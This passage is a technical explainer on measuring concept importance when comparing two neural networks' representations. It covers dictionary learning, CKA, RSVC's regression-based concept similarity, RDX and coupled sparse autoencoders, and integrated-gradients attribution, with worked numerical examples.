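# Measuring concept importance when comparing the internal representations of two neural models

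## Why a difference between two models needs a measure of importance

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights, which training adjusts until the outputs fit a set of examples. Two networks can do the same task about equally well but work differently inside. Researchers compare networks for many reasons. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) mentions the effects of updating a model, robustness, and the design of ensembles, which are groups of models that pool their predictions.

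One way to compare two networks is by the concepts inside them. A concept, such as a bluejay's tail or a patch of sky, is a pattern in a network's internal numbers that a person can recognise from the inputs that activate it most strongly. One network may have a concept that the other lacks, yet it would make almost the same decisions without that concept. Concept importance is a score for how much a network's outputs depend on a concept. An analyst can use it to separate the differences that affect decisions from those that hardly matter.

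### Activations, heads and concepts

Each layer of a network turns the numbers it receives into new numbers. The vector that a chosen layer produces for one input is the activation for that input. The chosen layer also divides the network into an encoder, g, which is everything up to and including that layer, and a head, h, which is everything after it. The whole network is then f(x) = h(g(x)), though some papers swap the two letters. In an image classifier, the head outputs one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction.

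A layer can have hundreds or thousands of units, and a recognisable pattern need not sit in any single one of them. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) therefore treated a concept as a direction in the space of activations. That paper's method needs labelled examples: an analyst collects photos of striped things and a set of random photos, trains a linear classifier to tell their activations apart, and takes the direction perpendicular to the boundary as "striped". Later methods look for directions without labels. They search for a small set of vectors that can approximately rebuild all the activations in a sample, and Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that several of them solve versions of one problem, dictionary learning:

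A ≈ UW

A holds the activations, with one row per input. W is the dictionary, with one row per concept direction. U holds the concept coefficients, which give the strength of each concept in each input.

An invented layer with three units and two concepts is enough to see how this works. Let the direction for a dog's face be (2, 0, 1) and the direction for grass be (0, 3, 1). Those two rows are W. Three pictures of St Bernards might then look like this:

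| Picture | Dog's-face coefficient | Grass coefficient | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on a lawn | 1 | 2 | (2, 6, 3) |
| Dog indoors | 1 | 0 | (2, 0, 1) |
| Close-up with some grass | 2 | 1 | (4, 3, 3) |

The first activation is 1 × (2, 0, 1) + 2 × (0, 3, 1) = (2, 6, 3), and the other two are calculated the same way. UW equals A exactly in this example, but in a real network it leaves a remainder. That remainder belongs to no concept, so later steps cannot assign it any importance.

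### What a single similarity score leaves out

The more common way to compare two layers skips concepts and produces one number. The best-known measure is centered kernel alignment, or CKA, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) introduced for this purpose in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. It starts from the activations of both models on the same inputs. For each model separately, one takes the dot product between the activations of every pair of inputs, which gives a table of how alike the model makes them. CKA measures how well the two tables agree. In its linear form,

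CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where X and Y are the two models' activations after subtracting each column's mean, and ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. The result lies between 0 and 1.

This design allows the two layers to have different widths, and the score stays the same if one rotates the activation space or multiplies all activations by a constant. Kornblith and colleagues used it to match corresponding layers in networks trained from different random starting weights, where earlier measures failed.

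A similarity score reduces the comparison of a whole layer to one number, such as 0.7 or 0.9. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) points out that such values have no intuitive meaning, and *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) notes that a summary over a whole population of units can hide the population's internal structure. For anyone interested in decisions, a more serious problem is that the score doesn't show what makes the two models alike or different, as Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025) note in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*. Their method, RSVC, instead compares two vision models concept by concept.

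A score computed from activations also leaves out the final classification layer. Klabunde and colleagues distinguish representational similarity (of activations) from functional similarity (of outputs) and warn that the two need not correlate. If two models' outputs differ, their activations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the whole difference. But models with very different activations can still agree in their outputs.

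Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, call two representations functionally similar for a task if, once you have either of them, the other adds no information about the correct answer. They call them representationally similar if the same is true for the entire input. Representational similarity in this strict sense guarantees functional similarity, but the reverse isn't true, because two models can keep different details that are irrelevant to the task, such as the grass behind a dog.

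Almudévar and Ortega's guarantee assumes heads that can extract all the available information, but actual heads may do different things with the same activations. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) can therefore find, in *Not all solutions are created equal*, that similar representations can go with different functions without contradicting the guarantee. They also show that different representations can go with the same function. They study two-layer linear networks, whose output for input x is RPx, where P is the first layer's weight matrix and R is the second's. If we insert any invertible matrix Q between the layers, followed by its inverse, the output (RQ⁻¹)(QP)x is still RPx, but the activations change from Px to QPx. Braun and colleagues used this freedom to arrange a network's activations in the shape of an elephant while it still solved its task perfectly. Ordinary trained networks may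 have less of this freedom, because in the same analysis, networks that tolerate noise in their weights have to use representations that reflect the task.

### Present in the model, or used by it

For any concept, we can ask whether it is present in a model and whether the model uses it. A concept is present if its coefficients help to rebuild the activations, or if a simple classifier can recover it from the activations. The model uses the concept for a given output if changing the concept's coefficient and rerunning the head changes that output.

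Fel and colleagues give the example of a picture of a St Bernard, where a grass concept might be important for describing the network's activations but not for classifying the dog. This can happen because the extraction step finds directions that reconstruct activations well, regardless of how the head uses them. The concepts that make sense to people are also not necessarily the ones a model uses to classify, so Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, want faithful importance estimates to guard against confirmation bias.

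Suppose the invented network's head computes the St Bernard score by multiplying the activations of the three units by 2, −1 and 3 and adding the results. One unit of dog's face then contributes 2 × 2 + 0 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 7. One unit of grass contributes 0 × 2 + 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0, because its effects through the second and third units cancel. The three pictures score 7, 7 and 14, and changing the amount of grass would not alter these scores, even though grass supplies (0, 6, 2) of the first picture's activation of (2, 6, 3).

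We can compare this network with two cut-down versions, one that keeps only the dog's-face concept and one that keeps only grass. Over the three pictures, linear CKA with the full model is 0.16 for the dog-only model and 0.98 for the grass-only model. The grass-only model's CKA is higher because grass varies most across these pictures. But the dog-only model can reproduce every St Bernard score with a head that multiplies its one coefficient by 7. No linear head can do that for the grass-only model, because the two pictures with equal scores have grass coefficients of 2 and 0, while the picture with double the score has a coefficient of 1, halfway between them.

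Something similar happens in real networks. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, argued that a good similarity measure should respond to changes that affect a model's behaviour and ignore the rest. They took the last layer of BERT, a language model, and deleted its principal components (the directions along which activations vary, ranked by how much) from the smallest upwards. They had to delete 97% of the components before the CKA distance from the original layer exceeded the distance between networks that differ only in their random seed. By then, the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on the activations to detect the sentiment of a sentence had dropped from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. This is good evidence that CKA overlooks low-variance directions that carry information. It is weaker evidence that BERT uses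 them, because the classifier measures what can be recovered from the layer, not what BERT does with it.

Projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis, a measure from 2018, already weights the parts of a comparison. It pairs up directions in two models and gives more weight to the "important" ones. Klabunde and colleagues describe importance in this measure as closeness to the raw activations, so a concept like grass could get a high weight without affecting any output. The RSVC paper also uses the word in two senses. Kondapaneni and colleagues at one point describe the coefficients in U as the importance of a concept for an image, but these coefficients measure the concept's presence. The importance scores that they calculate later measure its contribution to a decision.

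*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) gives the clearest example of how much presence and use can differ in a trained model. Huang and Chang trained a vision transformer to count black shapes on a grid. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and keeps one activation vector, or token, for each patch, plus a summary token for the whole image. To test presence, they trained linear classifiers to recover the count from single tokens. To test use, they copied a token's activation from a run on one image into a run on another and checked whether the predicted count changed.

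In the final layers, the classifiers recovered the count from the shapes' tokens with over 90% accuracy, but copying those tokens had no effect on the output. In the middle layers, the classifiers recovered the count poorly from the same tokens, yet copying one of them could change the prediction from 1 to 2. The summary token contained the count by the middle layers but affected the output only in the last ones. These results come from one small model on synthetic images, with 20 image pairs for the copying test, and the authors call their explanation preliminary. Still, one model is enough to show that information can be present in a representation without being used.

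Information that a model doesn't use can be left over from earlier processing, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) suggests. Neuroscientists ran into the same problem. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) cite work finding that much of the human visual system carries information about an object's category, but only some of it predicts how people categorise the object. They advise selectively removing or changing the information and checking whether later computation changes as expected.

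The middle-layer result raises a different problem for concept methods. A dictionary favours directions that account for much of the variation in the activations, so it may leave out a direction that varies little but strongly affects the output. A concept that is missing from the dictionary cannot receive an importance score.

### The steps, and what they should deliver

A comparison of two models that takes importance into account goes through six steps.

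1. Extract concepts from a chosen layer of each model, with a coefficient for every concept on every input.
2. Score how far the models share each concept. RSVC does this by predicting one model's coefficients from the other model's activations.
3. Attribute single decisions: take one output on one input and divide the credit for it among the concepts. RSVC uses integrated gradients here, which average the head's sensitivity to each concept along a path from a baseline to the actual coefficients.
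4. Combine the attributions over many inputs into one importance score per concept.
5. Set importance against similarity, so that concepts which one model relies on and the other lacks stand out from unshared concepts with little effect.
6. Test the result by removing or replacing concepts and checking whether the outputs move as the scores predict.

Attribution is possible because the head can take rebuilt activations as input in place of the original ones. The rebuilt activations for one picture are uW, where u is the picture's row of coefficients. We can set the grass coefficient in u to zero, leave the others unchanged, and measure how the head's output changes. The result applies only to that head, so a second model with the same grass concept needs its own scores.

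A good answer would be, for example, that on outdoor pictures the first model's St Bernard score depends heavily on grass, the second model's activations do not predict the first model's grass coefficients, and removing grass from the first model lowers that score. This identifies which difference matters and to which model. The answer has to specify the output because a concept that has no effect on the "St Bernard" score may determine the "lawn mower" score. It also has to specify the inputs, because grass could be absent from nine pictures in ten and still determine the score on the tenth.

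## Finding the concepts and scoring how far the models share them

RSVC compares two models one layer and one class at a time. To study the class "St Bernard", an analyst collects the photos that each model classifies as St Bernards. If a model mistakes a brown cow for a St Bernard, that photo goes into the model's set. Kondapaneni and colleagues group photos by prediction rather than by true label so that the concepts also reflect a model's mistakes.

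### Extracting concepts from patches

A whole photo usually shows several concepts at once, so Kondapaneni and colleagues cut patches from it, which are more likely to show a single concept, such as an ear or some grass. They resize each photo to 224×224 pixels and take 16 evenly spaced patches of 64×64 pixels, so a sample of 100 photos gives 1,600 patches. They then enlarge each patch to the network's input size and run it through the network separately. This works because the networks were trained on random crops of photos.

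RSVC needs one activation vector for each patch. A ResNet, a common type of convolutional network, produces a grid of vectors, one for each region of its input, so RSVC averages them. For a vision transformer, RSVC uses the summary token's vector.

RSVC next splits the patch activations A into coefficients U and a dictionary W. For ResNets, it uses non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which looks for the U and W without negative entries that best rebuild A. This suits a ResNet because its activations are never negative. Vision transformers have negative activations, so RSVC uses semi-NMF for them, which allows negative entries in W but not in U. Either way, a patch can't contain a negative amount of a concept. Kondapaneni and colleagues extract 10 concepts per class, which gives 10,000 concepts for a model trained on ImageNet, a standard photo collection with 1,000 classes.

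At this point the two models' coefficients aren't comparable, because they come from different photos. The analyst therefore merges the two sets of photos, runs all the patches through both models, and calculates new coefficients while keeping each dictionary fixed. For the first model, this means solving

minimise ‖A₁ − U₁W₁‖² subject to U₁ ≥ 0

which is a non-negative least squares problem. Take the invented dictionary with (2, 0, 1) for a dog's face and (0, 3, 1) for grass, and a new patch with the activation (4, 0, 0). Ordinary least squares would give 1.63 units of dog's face and −0.16 units of grass. With the constraint, the answer is 1.6 units of dog's face and no grass.

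### Predicting one model's concepts from the other's activations

RSVC then measures how well the second model's activations predict the first model's coefficients. The idea comes partly from Brain-Score, for which researchers use a network's activations to predict the responses of an animal's neurons. RSVC uses concepts in place of neurons. Kondapaneni and colleagues could have predicted the first model's individual units, but they judged that explaining every unit would be too complex for users.

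The prediction is a linear regression. Its weights, B, are the solution to

minimise (1/n) ‖A₂B − U₁‖² + λ‖B‖₁

where n is the number of patches and ‖B‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The second term is the lasso penalty. It pushes many weights to exactly zero, so the prediction relies on fewer of the second model's units and is less likely to fit chance patterns. Kondapaneni and colleagues set λ to 0.1 after trying several values on part of the data. Larger values lower the similarity scores, because more weights disappear.

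For each class and concept, they train five regressions on different parts of the training photos and average the weights. The regressions use between 80 and 3,200 patches per class. They then predict the coefficients for photos from the validation or test set. The concept similarity is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and actual coefficients, which ranges from −1 to 1. It ignores scale, so predictions that are all too small by the same factor can still score 1.

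The score works in one direction only. A low score means that the second model's activations don't predict a concept from the first. To find concepts that only the second model has, the analyst has to run the regression the other way, from A₁ to U₂.

Kondapaneni and colleagues compared DINO and MAE, two vision transformers that differ in how they learned from unlabelled images, after training both further on NABirds, a collection of bird photos. The average concept similarity was 0.80 in both directions. It was 0.89 for two DINO models that differed only in the random seed of the bird training.

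They also varied the training of a small ResNet on the same birds. Changing the random seed changed few concepts, and pretraining on ImageNet changed the most. Another network was trained without the 169 classes of waterbirds, and then only its final classification layer was retrained on all the birds. Its accuracy was 25%, against 34% for the ordinary network, yet the number of dissimilar concepts was only slightly higher. In this case at least, that number was a poor guide to the difference in performance.

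When a concept gets a low score, its top images can be misleading. The squared error in the regression penalises misses on the largest coefficients most heavily, so the predicted concept may have the same top images as the real one but differ on all the others. Kondapaneni and colleagues therefore also display the patches whose coefficients the regression overestimates and underestimates the most. For example, a ResNet-50 had a concept for volleyball players in action, with an emphasis on hands near or above the net. The regression from a smaller ResNet-18 overestimated the coefficients for balls high in the air and close-ups of nets, and underestimated those for players at the net. It had approximated the concept mainly by combining ResNet-18 units that responded to airborne balls, nets and players near them.

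### The same-model score as a ceiling

A cross-model score of 0.55 is hard to interpret on its own, so Kondapaneni and colleagues also predict each model's coefficients from that model's own activations. They call this result a baseline, though in practice it serves as an upper limit for the cross-model score. If a model's own activations score only 0.6 for a concept, then 0.55 from another model means that the two share nearly everything the regression can detect. If the model's own activations score 0.95, the same 0.55 indicates a real difference between the models.

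A linear regression can't perfectly predict a model's coefficients, even from that model's own activations. It could if the dictionary rebuilt every activation exactly and no concept direction were a combination of the others, because the coefficients would then follow the linear formula U = AWᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹. But real activations leave a remainder, and the formula then sometimes gives negative coefficients, as it did with the −0.16 units of grass. Negative coefficients aren't allowed, and a linear regression can't reproduce that constraint exactly. The lasso penalty and the limited number of patches reduce the accuracy further.

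Kondapaneni and colleagues found that same-model scores were well above cross-model scores, so the difficulty of the regression task doesn't fully explain the low cross-model scores. In some vision transformers, however, a few important concepts were difficult to predict even from the model's own activations, so a low cross-model score for those concepts is weak evidence that the models differ.

### Why not match the concepts one to one?

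A simpler method skips the regression, correlates each concept's coefficients with those of every concept in the other model, and keeps the highest correlation. Kondapaneni and colleagues also use this maximum-match correlation, but only for rough comparisons, because it depends on how each dictionary happens to divide a model's representation into concepts.

Their example is a dog's ears and snout, which one dictionary may merge into a single concept while the other keeps them apart. Suppose four patches show ears, a snout, both and neither, respectively. The second model's coefficients are (1, 0, 1, 0) for ears and (0, 1, 1, 0) for snouts. The first model has one concept for both, with coefficients (1, 1, 2, 0). This merged concept has a correlation of only 0.71 with each of the second model's concepts, although the two together contain all of its information. A regression can add the ear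 and snout coefficients and reach a correlation of 1.

One-to-one matching also misses concepts that are in the activations but not in the dictionary. For example, the second model may respond to collars, but not strongly enough for collars to be among its 10 concepts. Matching would then make collars look unique to the first model, while a regression on the full activations could still find them. A low match therefore doesn't show that one model lacks a concept, though a high match is good evidence that both have it. Kondapaneni and colleagues describe the maximum-match correlation as a noisy lower bound. When they calculated both measures for four pairs of models, the regression gave the higher score for most concepts.

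Regression can instead overstate how far the models share a concept. It counts the concept as present in the second model whenever a weighted sum of that model's units predicts the coefficients, whether or not the rest of the model uses that sum.

Matching concepts is faster than fitting regressions. For a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50 on all of ImageNet, matching concepts between all the selected layers took 4 hours on one graphics card, while the regressions for the last layer alone took 2.5 hours. The whole RSVC comparison took about 20 hours. Using the faster measure, Kondapaneni and colleagues found that similarity was highest between early layers, fell with depth, and rose slightly towards the end. They suggest that networks organise information in more similar ways as they get close to a decision.

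### The number of concepts changes the answer

Using 10 concepts per class is a compromise between reconstruction error and computing time. Kondapaneni and colleagues tried 5, 10, 15 and 20 on the first 200 classes of ImageNet. As expected, larger dictionaries reconstructed the activations better, but going from 10 to 20 concepts disproportionately increased the number of dissimilar ones.

Any claim such as "a fifth of this model's concepts are unique" therefore depends on a setting the analyst chose. The effect has at least two possible explanations. The extra concepts may be real but rarer patterns, on which models differ more than on the obvious ones, or they may be artefacts of requiring the factorisation to produce 20 concepts. Repeating the extraction on new patches would help distinguish these, since an artefact of one sample shouldn't reappear in the next. Either way, a comparison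 weighted by importance should be less sensitive to the setting than a simple count, provided the extra concepts have little effect on the outputs.

Reconstruction error also differs between models, and Kondapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain some of the patterns in their similarity scores.

### Looking for differences without a dictionary

When two models are very similar, separate dictionaries can be nearly identical and hide the difference the analyst is looking for. *Representational Difference Explanations* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) demonstrated this with a small network that recognises handwritten 3s, 5s and 8s, comparing an early version with 94% accuracy to the final one with 98%. Non-negative matrix factorisation produced nearly the same top images for both. The two versions differed in the smaller coefficients of untidy digits, which never appear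 among the top images. The paper also criticises RSVC for extracting concepts separately, because the resulting concepts partly overlap and are then hard to interpret.

Their alternative, RDX, trains no dictionary. For each image, it ranks all the other images by distance, once in each model. If D_A is the rank of image j among the neighbours of image i in model A, and D_B is its rank in model B, the difference between the models for that pair is

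G = tanh(γ · (D_A − D_B) / min(D_A, D_B))

Dividing by the smaller rank gives more weight to rank changes among close neighbours. With γ at 0.1, a pair ranked 1 in model A and 101 in model B gets a G of almost −1, while a pair ranked 500 in A and 600 in B gets −0.02. A clustering algorithm then searches for groups of images that are close together in A but not in B, and RDX displays each group as a grid of nine images.

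RDX did well in tests where the difference between the models was known in advance. In one test, Kondapaneni and colleagues deleted the concept "spotted wing" from a model that describes birds by 112 concepts. RDX showed that the altered model mixed birds with and without spotted wings, whereas a factorisation method produced grids unrelated to wings. RDX also beat the dictionary methods at picking pairs of images that are closer in one model than in the other. This is unsurprising because RDX searches for nearly the same thing, and Kondapaneni and colleagues warn against relying on this measure alone. The comparison didn't include RSVC's regression, so the results count against comparing two dictionaries by their top images, but not against the regression.

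RDX is also faster. It took 33 seconds on 5,000 bird photos, compared with 630 seconds for a sparse autoencoder, though RDX's memory use grows with the square of the number of images.

RDX has a serious drawback for measuring importance. Its concepts are sets of images, not directions in activation space, so there is no coefficient to set to zero before rerunning the head. In one comparison using maple photos, it took extra linear classifiers to suggest which of the differences RDX found mattered for classification. The comparison was between CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, and a version trained further on nature photos. RDX found that only the further-trained version had separate groups for the autumn leaves of red maples and the leaves of silver maples. But linear classifiers trained on either model's activations did reasonably well on both groups, so Kondapaneni and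 colleagues suspect that this difference is unimportant for classification. RDX also found a difference in another group, mostly young silver maples near rocks and water. On that group, the classifier for the further-trained version got 8 of 9 images right, while the one for CLIP got only 4.

### Training the two dictionaries together

Another option is to train both dictionaries at once, so that concept 40 in one model corresponds to concept 40 in the other. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder. Its encoder turns an activation into a long list of coefficients, nearly all zero, and its decoder multiplies those coefficients by the dictionary to rebuild the activation.

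*A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (Dhimoila, Picard et al., 2026) argues that methods of this kind pursue two different goals under one name. Let E₁ and E₂ be the two models' encoders, D₁ and D₂ their decoders, and a₁ and a₂ their activations for the same input.

- Translation means that D₂(E₁(a₁)) = a₂. The first model's coefficients, combined with the second model's dictionary, rebuild the second model's activation.
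- Concept consistency means that E₁(a₁) = E₂(a₂). Each concept has the same coefficient in both models.

If both autoencoders rebuild their activations perfectly, consistency implies translation, because applying D₂ to two equal lists of coefficients gives the same result. Translation implies consistency only if no two different lists of coefficients rebuild the same activation. Sparse autoencoders don't guarantee this, because their dictionaries have more concepts than the layer has dimensions (eight times as many in these experiments).

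Training can get stuck as a result. Suppose both models have a concept for dog faces, numbered 40 in the first dictionary and 75 in the second. The second decoder can store a copy of its dog-face direction at number 40 as well. Translation then works, but the concept still has different numbers in the two models.

Dhimoila and colleagues tested the two goals on three vision models and two language models, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. Their scores are averages of several transfer tests. In one, they trained a classifier on a few of the first model's concepts and applied it unchanged to the second model's coefficients, which works only if each number refers to the same concept in both models.

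| What the training rewards besides reconstruction | Translation, vision | Consistency, vision | Translation, language | Consistency, language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Translation | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| Consistency | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.70 |

Each reward mainly improved its own score. Consistency training on the vision models also lowered a separate score for concept quality from 0.91 to 0.58.

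The paper's own method, the coupled sparse autoencoder, combines both rewards. It applies them to as little as 1% of the inputs, and for the rest requires only that the overall distributions of activations and coefficients match. On the vision models it scored 0.732 for translation and 0.795 for consistency. Universal sparse autoencoders, which train for translation, scored 0.731 and 0.435. Crosscoders, which use one shared set of coefficients for both models, scored 0.596 and 0.794. The coupled autoencoder does well on both measures, though it only ties with each other method on that method's better one.

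It is less certain how much these scores mean to people, and in one test the benchmark agreed only loosely with human judgement. Dhimoila and colleagues showed eight volunteers the top images of a concept in one model and asked them to choose its counterpart in another model from two options. The volunteers were right 66.5% of the time for concepts that the benchmark rated as well aligned and 58.6% for those it rated as badly aligned, compared with 50% for guessing.

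Joint training could also erase the differences between models. Dhimoila and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 8 shared factors and 24 private ones per model. Translation training recovered 98.8% of the private factors, but the share of variance that the dictionaries explained fell from 99.4% to 84.7%. It also gave 97.5% of the shared factors the same number in both models, while consistency training did so for only 10%. On the real vision models, however, consistency training had been better at matching numbers, so it's hard to predict which reward will produce matching concepts.

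The maximum-match correlation measures a loose form of concept consistency. RSVC's regression is less demanding, because the second model doesn't need a matching concept, or even a dictionary. This makes it well suited to testing whether a second model lacks something. Joint training is more useful when the analyst wants one list of concepts that applies to both models. Separate dictionaries become impractical with many models, because the analyst would have to match thousands of features across all of them. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) addresses that case by measuring how consistently each dimension recurs across a large sample of models.

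### What stays outside the dictionary

RSVC's regression uses the second model's full activations, so it matters little if a shared concept is missing from that model's dictionary. But a concept missing from the first model's dictionary gets neither a similarity score nor an importance score. It might be missing because it is too rare to be among the 10 concepts of its class, or because, like the position of a dog relative to its owner, it is too large to fit in a patch.

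Even a small remainder can noticeably affect a class score. Suppose the invented network produces the activation (2, 6, 4) for a photo. Its head multiplies the three units by 2, −1 and 3, so the St Bernard score is 10. The best fit with the two concepts is 1.18 units of dog's face and 2.08 units of grass, which leaves a remainder with only 1.3% of the activation's squared length. But the score from the rebuilt activation is 8.3, so the remainder contributes about 17% of the original score.

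Conversely, the remainder, meaning the part of the activations that a dictionary fails to rebuild, sometimes matters little to a model's performance. Dhimoila and colleagues replace a model's activations with the rebuilt ones and measure how much of its performance remains. A score of 0 matches the performance with all coefficients set to zero, and a score of 1 matches the original model. Their separately trained vision dictionaries explained 84% of the variance in the activations and scored 1.07, so the models did slightly better without the remainder. The language dictionaries explained 62% and scored 0.95. These are averages, so the remainder could still decide a particular output.

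## Attributing a single decision to concepts

The next step is to take one photo and divide the credit for one output, such as the St Bernard score, among the concepts. Each concept gets a number, which is positive if the concept raised the output and negative if it lowered it. RSVC does this with integrated gradients, a method researchers first used to score the pixels of an image.

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) for concepts that an analyst defines with example photos. *Best of both worlds* (2021) combined TCAV with integrated gradients, and *Visual-TCAV* (2024) used a generalised form of integrated gradients to estimate how much such concepts contribute to the score of any class. Attribution is easier when the concepts come from a dictionary. Fel and colleagues treat the dictionary coefficients as the head's input,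 so any method that attributes an output to pixels can attribute it to concepts instead.

### Integrated gradients for concepts

For a photo with coefficients u, the head h turns the rebuilt activation uW into the chosen output:

s(u) = h(uW)

Credit only makes sense relative to a starting point, so the method needs a baseline, u′. The usual choice is a list of zeros, which stands for a photo with none of the concepts. The coefficients then move in a straight line from the baseline to their actual values:

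u′ + α(u − u′), with α going from 0 to 1

At each point on the line, the gradient ∂s/∂uᵢ is the rate at which the output changes if the coefficient of concept i increases and the others stay fixed. It equals the dot product of the concept's direction and the head's gradient at the rebuilt activation. The attribution of concept i is its average gradient along the line, multiplied by the distance its coefficient travels:

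φᵢ = (uᵢ − uᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂s/∂uᵢ(u′ + α(u − u′)) dα

The attributions sum to the change in output, a property known as completeness. To prove it, let p(α) be the output at point α on the line. As α increases, every coefficient moves at once, each at the rate uᵢ − uᵢ′, so the chain rule gives

p′(α) = Σᵢ (uᵢ − uᵢ′) × ∂s/∂uᵢ

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives p(1) − p(0), which is s(u) − s(u′). Integrating the right side gives the sum of the attributions. Therefore

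Σᵢ φᵢ = s(u) − s(u′)

The output may have kinks, as it does in networks with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. The proof still works as long as the line crosses the kinks only at isolated points.

Completeness holds for the rebuilt activation, not the original. In the earlier example, rebuilding lowered the St Bernard score from 10 to 8.3. With a zero baseline, the attributions are 8.3 for the dog's face and 0 for grass, so they leave out the remaining 1.7 of the original score. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, point out that checking an explanation against the model requires a surrogate that calculates the output from the concepts. Here the surrogate is h(uW), and attributions that divide its output perfectly can still misdescribe the original model.

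A computer replaces the integral with an average over m points:

φᵢ ≈ (uᵢ − uᵢ′) × (1/m) × Σₖ ∂s/∂uᵢ(u′ + (k/m)(u − u′)), with k going from 1 to m

Kondapaneni and colleagues use 30 steps, with code based on the Xplique library. Fel and colleagues also use 30 points, but they apply the trapezoidal rule, which includes both ends of the line and gives each half weight. Completeness provides a simple check on the approximation. If the attributions don't add up to s(u) − s(u′), the line needs more points.

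The main text of Fel and colleagues' paper and the RSVC paper both print a different path, αu′ + (1 − α)(u − u′), which runs from u − u′ to u′. For a coefficient of 3 and a baseline of 1, it covers the values from 2 down to 1 instead of from 1 up to 3. With a zero baseline, the printed path becomes (1 − α)u, which is the correct line in reverse and has the same average gradient. Both papers use a zero baseline, so the misprint doesn't affect their results. But with any other baseline, the printed path generally gives attributions with the wrong sum. Fel and colleagues give the standard formula in their appendix.

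### When the output is saturated

Suppose two concepts feed into an output that can't exceed 1:

s(u) = min(u₁ + u₂, 1)

A photo has coefficients of 1.5 and 0.5 on two concepts. The output is 1, and it would still be 1 if both coefficients were halved.

On the line from zero, the coefficients at point α are 1.5α and 0.5α, which sum to 2α. Both gradients are 1 until α reaches 0.5 and 0 after that. The average gradient is 0.5 for each concept, so the attributions are 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. They sum to 1, the whole change in output. With only five steps, the average in the formula above would be 0.4 and the attributions would be 0.6 and 0.2, which would fail the check because they sum to 0.8 instead of 1.

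Other methods give different results for the same photo. The simplest is the plain gradient, ∂s/∂uᵢ at the actual coefficients, which TCAV is based on. It is 0 for both concepts here because the output has stopped rising. Gradient times input multiplies the plain gradient by the coefficient, so it is also 0 for both.

Ablation removes one concept at a time. Removing the first concept lowers the output from 1 to 0.5, a loss of 0.5. Removing the second leaves the output at 1, a loss of 0.

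CRAFT uses total Sobol indices, which come from sensitivity analysis. Fel and colleagues multiply every coefficient by its own random number between 0 and 1, its mask, then rebuild the activation and rerun the head. If Y is the resulting output and Mᵢ is the mask of concept i, the index is

Sᵢ = E[Var(Y | all masks except Mᵢ)] / Var(Y)

The numerator is how much the output varies as Mᵢ changes with the other masks held fixed, averaged over the possible values of those masks. Each index includes its concept's interactions with other concepts, so the indices can sum to more than 1, as they do in the example (0.92 and 0.15).

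| Method | First concept | Second concept | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0 | 0 | How fast does the output change with slightly more of the concept? |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 | How much would the whole coefficient contribute at that rate? |
| Ablation, one at a time | 0.5 | 0 | How much would the output fall if only this concept were missing? |
| Integrated gradients | 0.75 | 0.25 | How much of the rise from the baseline is due to this concept if all of them grow in proportion? |
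| Total Sobol index | 0.92 | 0.15 | How much of the output's variance involves this concept if all of them are weakened at random? |

These numbers are all correct, but they measure different things, and an analyst can easily mistake one for another. The second concept's 0.25 doesn't mean that removing it would lower the output by 0.25. Ablation can also understate a concept's importance when another concept can replace it. If both coefficients are 1, removing either concept alone changes nothing, so ablation gives both a score of 0, even though removing both would reduce the output from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients gives them 0.5 each.

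The shares also depend on the path. Starting from zero again, suppose the first coefficient rises all the way to 1.5 before the second moves. The first concept then gets a share of 1 and the second gets 0. If the second coefficient rises first, each concept gets 0.5. Both divisions sum to 1 because the proof of completeness works for any path made of smooth pieces. Completeness alone is therefore not a reason to choose the straight line.

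In *Causal Integrated Gradients*, Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026) replace the straight-line path with one that follows a known causal graph, because the straight line treats the inputs as independent when some of them may cause others. In their main application, the inputs are gene activity levels, and ordinary integrated gradients tends to give more credit to a gene near the end of a causal chain than to the gene that regulates it. Their path passes some of the credit back up the chain. Concepts can also depend on one another, but a dictionary doesn't include a causal graph, so the analyst would have to supply one.

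Fel and colleagues chose Sobol indices for CRAFT because these can be computed from a network's outputs alone, without gradients. Gradients in large networks are noisy, and TCAV's scores get noisier as the chosen layer gets further from the output. In CRAFT's tests on more than 100,000 images, removing concepts in order of their Sobol index lowered the class score faster than removing them in order of their TCAV score. However, a Sobol index is never negative, so it can't show whether a concept counts for or against a class.

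### A linear head makes most methods agree

In many image classifiers, the last step is a single linear layer. It calculates a score for each class, the logit, and a function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. If the concepts come from the layer just before it, the penultimate layer, and the output is a logit, the head is

h(a) = a·v + b

where a is the activation, v holds the class's weights, and b is a constant. Replacing a with the rebuilt activation gives

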